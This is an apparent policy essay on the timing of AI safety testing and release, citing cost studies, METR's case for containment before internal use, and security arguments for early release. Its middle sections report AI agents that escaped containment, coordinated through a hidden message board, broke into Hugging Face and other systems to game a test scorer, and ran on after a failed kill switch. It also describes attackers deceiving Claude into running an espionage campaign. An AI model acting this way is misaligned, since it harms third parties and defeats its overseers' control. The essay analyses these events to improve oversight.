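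The attacks did much less damage than people had feared. Deniz describes an unpatched decoy holding $2,000 in Bitcoin that a researcher broke into in only about 19 hours, so the danger was real. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no wave of attacks by late October, and Sanabria knew of successful attacks only on decoy servers. This makes it hard to believe the headline on Ferreira's article, that the exploit was ravaging servers. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The flaws were difficult to exploit and many people patched quickly, and it is hard to say which helped more. Either way, site owners paid for the emergency work and the closures.

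The two cases also differ in more than timing. The PHP flaws could be fixed without making PHP less useful, whereas the fix for HAWK removed the reason to use it. The PHP case also shows that noticing a bug early is not enough. The maintainers had two years' warning about at least one of the bugs, but nobody had shown them that an attacker could use it. CAISI gave OpenAI that kind of demonstration when it turned two apparently harmless flaws into a working attack.

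How far the infrastructure argument applies to an AI product depends on how the company supplies it. Open-weight models share PHP's problem, because every user has to replace their own copy. A hosted model is easier to repair, but once customers depend on it, the company can't withdraw it without hurting them. Some repairs also change how a model behaves. If a hospital has built its procedures around an agent that is allowed to read email, and the safe repair is to stop it reading email, the repair disrupts those procedures even if the update arrives instantly.

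### Does a late repair cost more?

Software engineers often say that a mistake costs ten or a hundred times more to fix after release than at the start. If this were generally true, companies could justify early testing on engineering costs alone. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation they found for the belief to a 1981 textbook by Barry Boehm and related works. People from Toshiba and IBM had reported that fixes on large projects cost 137 and 117 times more after delivery than early in development, but they hadn't published the underlying data. Another paper cited nine sources as studies of the effect, but only one was based on real projects.

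Menzies and colleagues then tested the belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged when each mistake entered the project, when they removed it and how many minutes the work took. If delay really made repair much harder, mistakes that survived into later phases should have taken far longer to fix. The median times were these:

| Mistake made during | Early repair | Later repair |
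|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes, in requirements review | 24 minutes, in unit testing |
| Requirements | 13 minutes, in requirements review | 24 minutes, in system testing |
| Coding | 10 minutes, in code review | 16 minutes, in acceptance testing |

Only the threefold increase for planning mistakes differed statistically from the other phases in its group. Requirements mistakes that developers caught in integration testing took 33 minutes to fix, but the times varied so much that this figure could be noise. Even at the 90th percentile, where unusually difficult repairs should show up, no increase came close to those in the older literature.

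The data end before delivery, so they don't cover what happens after release. Menzies and colleagues reply that older studies had found steep increases well before delivery, and that the absence of such increases in their data casts doubt on the whole pattern. That is a good argument against a cost that climbs steadily from phase to phase, but a weaker one against a sudden jump at release, when the developer first has to get the fix to people outside the company. A 1995 report from the telecoms company Nortel did find that patching software in the field cost far more than fixing it during system testing, though its age limits how far the finding applies to modern products.

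The projects were also small, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months, and all of the teams tracked their work with a disciplined method. Menzies and colleagues allow that delay may still be expensive in very large systems, in software that must be exceptionally reliable, and where an early design decision is hard to reverse. A frontier AI model with its safeguards seems closer to those cases than to a typical banking website, but nobody has done the equivalent study for AI.

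Early testing may still reduce costs that the study didn't count. The study logged the developers' time, but not the time customers spent installing patches, the income lost while a website was closed, or the value of anything an attacker stole. These were probably the larger costs in the PHP emergency. OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent fits the study's findings quite well, because it shows that a late fix can take engineers little time. A company that hopes outside testing will pay for itself through lower repair bills may be disappointed. It is more likely to recover the money by avoiding an attack on its customers, or by finding a bad design before they depend on it.

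### The company's objections

The most obvious drawback of outside testing is delay. A model that is ready to sell earns nothing while testers examine it, and a competitor may launch first. But much of the testing can happen while the company finishes the product. AISI worked on prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards from May 2025, meeting the company about once a week, and neither side tied the work to a particular launch. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that a continuing collaboration finds more than a single test. Without a deadline, though, some findings will come after release, so a company that wants to find the difficult flaws before customers use the product has to start testing early.

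A rough calculation shows when this would be worth the money. Let *p* be the chance that outsiders find a flaw which would otherwise lead to an attack after release. Let *L* be the company's loss from that attack, *F* the cost of fixing the flaw before release, and *C* the cost of the testing, including any delay. The company gains on average if

*p* × (*L* − *F*) > *C*

If the testing costs $5 million, the fix costs $1 million and *p* is 5%, the testing pays for itself when the attack would have cost the company more than $101 million. If testing in parallel with development cuts the cost of testing to $1 million, that figure falls to $21 million. An attack on an agent with access to thousands of customers' email and bank accounts could easily cost that much, though an attack on a chatbot that only recommends recipes probably wouldn't.

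The value of *p* is unknown, which is why some people complain that the benefit is unclear. I think the complaint is fair.

 

The published successes come from companies that were pleased with the results, and without a count of the tests that found nothing, nobody can calculate a success rate. Governments also test partly to learn about AI's risks, as UK AISI acknowledges, so they may not look where the company would most like them to. Companies keep taking part, which suggests they see some benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic made their first agreements with the US government in 2024, and Axios reports that both had renegotiated them by May 2026. However, they may value good relations with the government as well as the bug reports.

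Companies also worry about secrets. AISI's testers were effective because they had access to models without protections, descriptions of the safeguards and the reasoning of the monitoring models, all of which would be very useful to a thief or a competitor. The PHP leak shows that news of a flaw can get out before the fix is ready, even when its finders reported it privately. A company can reduce the risk by letting testers work on its own systems, giving each team only what it needs, and fixing flaws quickly enough that a leaked report is soon out of date. It can't eliminate the risk, and for some secrets a small, closely vetted team will be better than a large one.

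Finally, if a company releases a product despite a written report of a flaw and someone gets hurt, a plaintiff can use the report as evidence that the company knew. This is a current concern because California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI alleges that an attack by the company's agents was foreseeable. Detailed safety promises carry a similar risk. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague. They respond that the frameworks are supposed to hold companies accountable in this way.

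Companies also have a self-interested reason to accept outside testing. A company that avoids tests can still be accused of missing a flaw it should have known about. If it receives a report and quickly fixes the flaw, it has evidence that it took care. A report harms the company most when the company ignores it. This argument is weaker for flaws like prompt injection, which a company can reduce but not remove, because it will always be releasing a product with a known weakness.

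Fear of lawsuits may lead companies to accept outside testing but keep control of what the testers publish. All 12 frameworks scored zero for committing not to interfere with outsiders' findings. A company that controls publication can still fix the flaws testers find, but it gives up some of the test's commercial value. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI agent has more reason to trust a favourable report if the seller couldn't have suppressed an unfavourable one.

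## The view that testing at release comes too late

METR argued in January 2025 that a model can do serious harm before the public has access to it, and that rules centred on release therefore begin too late. This contradicts the assumption, in the arguments for early testing so far, that the danger starts at release.

METR considered several ways that a model could lead to harm. Thieves could take the model's files, or the research secrets they would need to build their own. Employees could misuse the model in secret, for ideological or practical reasons. The model itself could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research, copying itself off the company's computers or coercing people into helping it. A test shortly before release can't undo an earlier theft or catch an agent that misbehaved during training. METR pointed out that society demands strong security from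 people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology, long before anyone deploys the results. It also objected to secrecy, because a company that quietly builds a dangerous model exposes people to a risk they don't know about and never agreed to.

In the exposure formula, R was the date of public release, but for someone who steals the model, R is the date of the theft. Suppose testers discover a capability 60 days before release, and someone steals the model the same day. R is then 60 days earlier for that thief. If defenders still need 90 days and the thief needs 10, the exposure is 80 days instead of 20. This exposure is only to that thief, unless the thief passes the files on.

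Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, took a stronger position in 2026. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He expected a capable model with bad aims to do harm during training or internal tests. Hobbhahn had also worked on *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which predicted that companies would deploy the most advanced systems internally first.

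In May 2026, METR published a study of how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta used unreleased models. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, it concluded that models now had the means, motive and opportunity to run small operations inside a company without its permission. The law mostly did not yet address the risks of internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and EU law, applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets round human oversight.

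### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one of several research models that the company was training in May and June 2026 and never intended to release. OpenAI wanted the agents running on this model to work separately and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know about the agents' message board. Their staff closed some of the gaps, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

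One of these tests was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up, and some began to look for help on other companies' systems, including Hugging Face.

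The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing products, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on other services. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though the company found no effect on its customers' data.

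Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July, nine days after the models first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Within hours, agents had found a way to cheat, but they expected the scorer to reject the answers. OpenAI's scorer didn't actually check how an agent had got its answer, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores. One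 agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then returned to the goal of finding a solution.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company limited what they could examine. They looked almost entirely at that one week and didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the security breach.

The incident closely fits METR's 2025 argument. OpenAI never planned to release the main model, so a test tied to release would not have covered it. The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only for a Critical model. On 7 August, about four weeks after the break-in, OpenAI determined for the first time that a model, Astra, might be Critical.

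### Other tests that reached real systems

Outside testers had similar trouble that month, and OpenAI (2026) described two cases in August. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access in a cyber range so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. AISI noticed three days after the test began and contained the activity about an hour later. Irregular, a security firm, meant to run its test offline but set it up wrongly. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real one. Irregular found no effect beyond that site's own data.

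Anthropic searched more than 141,000 runs of hacking tests for similar events, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had reached real systems from a partner's test environment. Two affected companies hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. Such incidents were rare, at about one in 47,000 runs, but developers run these tests in very large numbers.

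On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed some milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting round limits on what Claude could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the hacking tests.

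IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a message about a homicide through a form, saying "I may have information regarding this case". Haiku 4.5 is a small model that was already on public sale, so this wasn't a powerful new model doing harm before release. Filling in the form also took no hacking skill. The October cases are better evidence that testing any agent on the live internet can affect strangers.

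### Did the search cause the harm?

These events complicate the main argument. OpenAI was looking for dangerous capabilities before release, as supporters of early testing recommend, and its testing led to the kind of attack that such testing is supposed to help prevent. Hugging Face had no time to prepare for it.

Thorough elicitation probably made this more likely. OpenAI found that some agents tried riskier strategies as they reasoned more about a task. A weaker test would have been safer, but OpenAI would have learned less from it.

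Still, the test was only part of the cause. Agents had reached the internet without permission during training in May, before the July test, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced some elaborate forms of cheating. Without the test, the company would still have had the same model but would have known less about it.

Supporters of pre-release testing can also reply that OpenAI found the capability before the public had it, and that the fault lay in containment. A good deal of evidence supports this. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model and told the makers of the affected software about the flaws its models had found. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The company could have kept such monitoring on during the test, because monitoring, unlike refusals,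 doesn't hide what a model can do. OpenAI also had about six weeks between the first signs of trouble and the attack.

A second escape, on 20 September, gives some idea of how much better containment can help. By then, OpenAI had isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but got onto the real internet and used a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The two escapes compare as follows:

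| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' task | Hacking test | Search task in training |
| What they reached | Hugging Face, other services and OpenAI's research systems | A public chatbot service |
| Time from internet access to the alarm that led OpenAI to investigate | 11 days | Within 15 minutes |

The July figure runs from 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, to 19 July. The monitoring was much faster the second time, and staff got the alert three minutes after the system raised it. But OpenAI still failed to keep the agent offline. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company wrote. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported that the kill switch had failed, and a fast alert is less useful if nobody can stop the run.

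Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, doubts that containment can keep up with stronger models. He told Axios that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for "a thing that is much smarter than you". The incidents so far don't settle whether he is right. In July, OpenAI missed warnings it could have acted on, and Irregular made a configuration mistake. More careful work could have prevented both failures, but it might not be enough to contain a much stronger model.

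The containment reply therefore works as a defence of testing, but accepting it means accepting much of METR's case. A company that has to contain a model during its tests needs good security and monitoring before it knows the results, which is well before release.

### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also blames poor containment. He sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights the whole community shares. On that theory, a company can endanger the public by how it develops and tests a model, even if it never sells the model.

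The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. It also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court hasn't ruled on the allegations.

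The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently. The state also wants orders that would change how the company works and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, and these could matter much more.

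### What an earlier start would involve

At a minimum, METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Some evaluators want outside testing to start during training, which would also help outside testers who now get only days with a finished model. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, may be easier to detect during training than in the finished model. The essay presents this as likely but very uncertain. If so, testers who see only the finished model could miss evidence that was visible earlier.

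Earlier testing alone wouldn't have solved the July problem, since a test with the same weak containment could have led to an earlier break-in. This is why METR also asks for forecasts. A developer can measure how scores rise across smaller or older models, estimate what the next one will be able to do, and prepare its security for that. METR thinks developers should avoid building models that their protections can't handle. Forecasts can be wrong, especially if a skill improves suddenly, so a cautious developer would prepare for more than it expects. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it held back its largest training run and studied smaller ones first.

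A secure, offline test is safer for third parties, but it may underestimate what a model could do with the tools and information available online. AISI connected its range to the internet because real attackers use the internet. Testers who stay offline can make up some of the difference by putting tools and copies of web pages inside the test environment.

The last demand is for more openness while a model is still private. METR wants companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and explain how they decide whether to build larger models, and it wants stronger protection for whistleblowers. It accepts that some details must stay secret for security. After the Hugging Face attack, it also asked companies to log incidents and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.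 The dispute over the number of incidents, 27 or 80, is a good argument for such a log. If governments received it, they wouldn't have to rely on what a company chose to publish.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wants governments to step in even earlier, by defining which systems are too risky to build and demanding safety guarantees before development starts (*Why we should regulate AI before development*).

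### What developers have changed

After the September escape, OpenAI stopped the affected run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the second pause in three months. The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI won't restart the affected run and planned a new one with more training against such behaviour.

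On 23 October, OpenAI announced that frontier models would no longer have live internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It had also set its strongest models to attack the new containment. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A company is much better off learning this from its own exercise than from another victim, but the findings suggest that the latest version of the containment may still have gaps.

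By November, OpenAI could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It had also begun to require a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admits it can't yet make these as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation or nuclear power.

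Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic suspended live web access for its internal evaluations. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to 北京商报.

These steps meet several of METR's demands, but the companies chose most of them after something had gone wrong, and could reverse these steps. OpenAI itself now wants governments to require developers to secure the systems they control (OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*).

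### Moving the test, not abolishing it

METR still wants developers to test before release. Its complaint is that companies and governments neglect everything that comes earlier.

Hobbhahn's statement sounds more like a rejection, but it is most convincing about models that misbehave on their own. Release still matters for deliberate misuse. The July agents had a narrow aim, and the known damage was limited. There would be many more criminals with the same capability, and they would choose targets for money or disruption. A developer that accepted everything METR asks for would still need to know, before release, what criminals could do with its model.

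The view therefore mostly applies the main argument to an earlier stage. It also requires the developer to have containment and monitoring ready before the first serious test. The Centre for Future Generations goes further than a change of timing, because a government that forbids a system outright doesn't need to wait for its test results.

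## The view that releasing early is safer than waiting

Some people share METR's worry about powerful models that only their developers can use, but draw the opposite conclusion about release. They want developers to release models sooner to narrow the gap between internal and public models. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, advises against holding back a model unless its developer also slows internal use and the development of the next model.

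Other supporters of early release come from computer security. They think most defenders need the best models now, and that attackers will manage with or without those models.

### What a wide gap does

The essay is mainly about the risk that AI systems, or a few people who control them, seize power. Before releasing a model, a developer uses it internally to build a stronger one, then uses that one to build the next. By the time a released model could take over, an earlier, unreleased model may have shaped its goals. A delay just before release doesn't prevent this, because the internal cycle continues while everyone else works with older models.

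The essay argues that this makes society slower to react. Legislators, businesses and outside researchers judge AI largely by the models they can use, so they will underestimate what is coming if those models are months old. A wide gap between internal and public models also gives a few companies sole use of the strongest systems. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises the same concern about the restrictions on Mythos. For models that can nearly automate AI research, the essay favors public release before companies use them for that research, which reverses the usual order.

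The author concedes that delaying release is probably good for limiting hacking and other misuse in the near term, but considers its effect unclear over roughly one to five years and likely bad in the long run. In principle, developers could keep defenders permanently ahead by always holding back their newest models. But this would be expensive and take great discipline, and a single lapse would expose an unprepared public to a large jump in capability.

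I find the argument about awareness less convincing than the one about power. Published test results can raise some of the awareness that a release would, as when British ministers used AISI's tests of Mythos Preview to warn businesses. But they can't let a small company or a university use the model.

### Defenders outside the circle

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, sees AI hacking as a faster version of an old contest, in which attackers look for bugs and defenders try to find and fix them first. Suppose a bank and a criminal have the same model. The bank can run it on its own source code, which the criminal usually can't see, and any flaw the bank fixes stays fixed. On this view, equal access favours the bank, while limiting access to selected organisations leaves out smaller banks, hospitals and utilities.

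The example holds only if the bank acts on what it finds, and it doesn't cover software that the bank bought from someone else and can't repair. But it does show a real drawback of delay, because a defender without the model can't use it to search code that only that defender has.

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe draws on his long career in the industry. Testers hired to break into the companies where he worked succeeded "to an alarming degree". If attackers can already get in when they choose, he reasons, more zero-days won't help them much. If a lack of zero-days had been holding attackers back, breaches should have surged once AI could find them, and he saw no surge. Defenders are short of labour, and AI might eventually give them a hundred agents for every security engineer. Saxe thinks that turning models into reliable defensive tools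 will take the widest possible range of people, including students and open-source volunteers.

Saxe also argues that defenders gained more than attackers from strong encryption, which governments tried to restrict in the 1990s, and from Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made attacks that later raised similar fears. He says he would support locking down a model if the evidence justified it.

Some more recent evidence is less reassuring. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers hacking operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group linked to Russian espionage had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. In another case, criminals went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show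 whether successful attacks have become more common overall, the question on which Saxe's argument depends.

The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking that used its stronger Fable and Mythos models. Supporters of caution can credit the restrictions on Mythos, but supporters of release can point out that Fable was on public sale, with strong safeguards, for part of that period.

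### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

In June 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US government order came closer to testing both sides' arguments. Researchers at Amazon had raised a security concern, and the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to R Street, the order in practice cut off access for everyone.

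Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised a protest letter. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes the letter as saying the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Stamos said the government was alarmed that Fable could write a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is real. An attacker can develop one into a working attack, but a defender can also use it to understand what needs protecting. The letter said several other models could write proofs of concept too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi 2.7. Nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes their fear that American companies would stop building defensive tools.

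On 22 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for vetted defenders. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known flaws. Mythos Preview had scored 83.1%. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, after about three weeks according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

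The protesters' argument supports both sides. If other models could do what Fable did, attackers gained little from Fable, but defenders also lost little when it disappeared. R Street's argument has the same problem. The group cites Aisle, a security startup, which found that all eight open-weight models it tested could detect a FreeBSD flaw that Mythos had made famous. Aisle gave the models the relevant code, so their task was much easier than searching a whole operating system. If cheap open models really are that good, the hospitals that Anthropic didn't select can use them too.

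The better complaint is that a security team that had built its work around Fable lost it overnight, while criminals could switch to whatever else worked. This disruption is a strong argument against withdrawing a model suddenly, but a weaker one against testing it for a few weeks before anyone relies on it.

### Do delays help less careful rivals?

Stamos also thinks it is foolish to hold back American models when Chinese open models are close behind and, he says, China is stockpiling software flaws. A developer that waits can lose customers and influence to one that tests less.

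But releasing a model also helps rivals, who can use it for their own AI research or train on its answers. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest downside of releasing, but says the benefits probably outweigh it, and suggests blocking the use of public models for frontier AI research. Whether delaying release helps or hurts a careless rival therefore depends on how much the rival relies on released models.

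Nathan Lambert, who advocates open models, takes a middle position in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He calls it a "total blessing" that open models reproduce a closed model's abilities 6 to 18 months later, because the delay gives people time to monitor the frontier. He objects to relying on one private company to judge the security of the world's infrastructure, and thinks strong open models make it easier for outsiders to assess the danger. But he concedes that hacking might be the point beyond which releasing weights becomes morally grey.

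### What many users can find

A large number of users will run into rare problems that a test team misses. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 100,000. A team that runs 10,000 independent conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it even once:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

A million conversations would produce about ten cases. Expert testers find cases at a higher rate because they look where trouble is likely. The developer also learns nothing from those ten cases if nobody notices or reports them. Attackers won't report theirs, so the developer has to find them, as Anthropic did in September 2025.

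Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group of hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, got into a handful of them.

The attackers built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. The human operators picked the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving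 the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, leaving people with perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection in mid-September. Over the next ten days, its investigators traced the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They used Claude to work through the data. Afterwards the company improved its classifiers that flag hacking and began prototyping ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

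Outside researchers doubted that this was a turning point. Dan Tentler, a specialist in complex breaches, asked in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) why attackers should get so much more out of these models than everyone else. The attackers used familiar tools that defenders can already detect, and most of the attacks failed. Claude also invented results, including passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its claims. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary published by the University of Melbourne, criticised Anthropic for leaving out the technical traces that other defenders could search for on their networks.

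These objections to the word "autonomous" and to the quality of the disclosure are fair, but they don't undermine the case for learning from use. Anthropic discovered that a state-backed group was using its product to run intrusions, and it learned how the group had deceived the model and where the model had failed at the group's tasks.

### Could a test have foreseen it?

Testers had already seen most of the abilities used in the campaign. Irregular tested Claude Opus 4 on 48 hacking challenges, and its *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that the model solved 31, including 80% of those on attacking websites. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), published two months before the company detected the campaign, noted much better execution of multi-step attacks. The main weakness was long-term planning. Irregular wrote that the models still struggled to keep a coherent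 plan "without extensive scaffolding", meaning software around the model that keeps track of the work, which the hackers went on to build.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. It hasn't said which version of Claude the hackers used, but its tests of Opus 4.1 show what it was looking for at the time. Its report on those tests, the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, lists "significant parallelization by elite actors" among the threats, which is close to what happened. But Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking, so the company ran only some of its hacking tests. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 challenges, compared with 16 for its predecessor. Because the improvement looked small, Anthropic held no expert red-teaming sessions and ran no new tests with government partners.

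A more ambitious test could probably have revealed the method in advance. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* recommends testing the model, its tools and the surrounding software together in realistic attacks, and checking how the activity would look in the developer's logs. Irregular sells such tests, but its advice fits this case well because each request looked like ordinary security work and the attack was recognizable only from the sequence. A test team could have split an attack into innocent-looking requests and checked whether the monitoring detected it.

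Anthropic could not have learned from any test which group would try this, against whom, or when. A warning probably would not have changed the release either, because the company had named the threat but had no threshold that required it to act.

### How developers find problems after release

This case relied mainly on usage monitoring. Automated classifiers flag suspicious requests or patterns, and investigators follow up on the serious ones and look for links between accounts. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, and used what it learned from them to update its classifiers.

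Attackers can hide from monitoring by posing as another customer. In one of the 2026 cases, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Irregular warns that a careful group could also split its work among several AI providers, so each sees only a harmless fragment.

Bug bounties rely on researchers choosing to report the flaws they find. A company publishes a list of what researchers may attack and how much it will pay. When a researcher privately reports a flaw, the company confirms the flaw, pays the researcher and fixes the problem. The company reaches people it would never have thought to hire, and it pays only for results. However, a valuable flaw may be worth more to a criminal than the bounty. Bounty hunters can also be criminals themselves. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bounties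 of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into.

Incident reports spread what one victim or developer has learned. The non-profit MITRE, which keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, has added an entry on the 2025 campaign. Defenders who have never dealt with Anthropic can compare the entry with what they see on their own networks. Such reports depend on someone noticing the attack and being willing to talk about it.

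Bounties and incident reports still work when a model's weights are open, and researchers can examine the model more closely than a hosted one. Monitoring mostly fails, because the developer receives no record of the requests. If the 2025 group had used a downloaded model, the victims might have detected the intrusions, but no AI company would have seen all 30 targets together.

The cost of running a large model limits some attackers. Lambert guesses that a model the size of Mythos would need roughly 100 high-end chips, which together would cost about $10,000 a day. Many attackers would have to rent the chips, and the rental company could screen its customers. But a state could buy its own, and smaller models need far fewer. The argument that many users help the developer find problems is therefore much stronger for a hosted model than for open weights, where the developer learns less and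 can't act on most of what it learns.

### How much can a smaller release teach?

Supporters of waiting reply that a developer can learn from use without giving the model to everyone. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI noticed this behavior during limited, monitored internal use, paused access, and wrote new tests based on it. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything, so developers also need monitoring and a way to withdraw a model.

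Developers can test a model before release and monitor it afterwards, and Anthropic's 2025 system card promised both. The choice is how many people get the model at each stage. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a release to selected partners misses most of the benefit of a public one, because it does little for public awareness and reveals less about what the model can do.

I think developers can learn much of what a wide release would teach them about accidents from a gradual one. If a model damages files once in 100,000 tasks, a few thousand busy users will probably reveal it. A gradual release is less informative about deliberate misuse, because vetted partners don't behave like spies. Only a wide release can show how real attackers use the model, but it does so by letting them attack real victims. Developers learn less from a test team that imitates attackers, but this does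 much less harm.

### How long is worth waiting?

Another week of delay is worthwhile as long as

*q* × *S* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the week turns up a serious problem, *S* is the harm avoided by dealing with it before release, and *c* is what the week costs everyone who would have used the model well. Say *S* is $1 billion, and *q* starts at 10% and halves each week as testers run out of easy finds. The first week is worth $100 million, the second $50 million and the third $25 million. If *c* is $30 million, the developer should release after two weeks. If it is $10 million, the developer should wait four.

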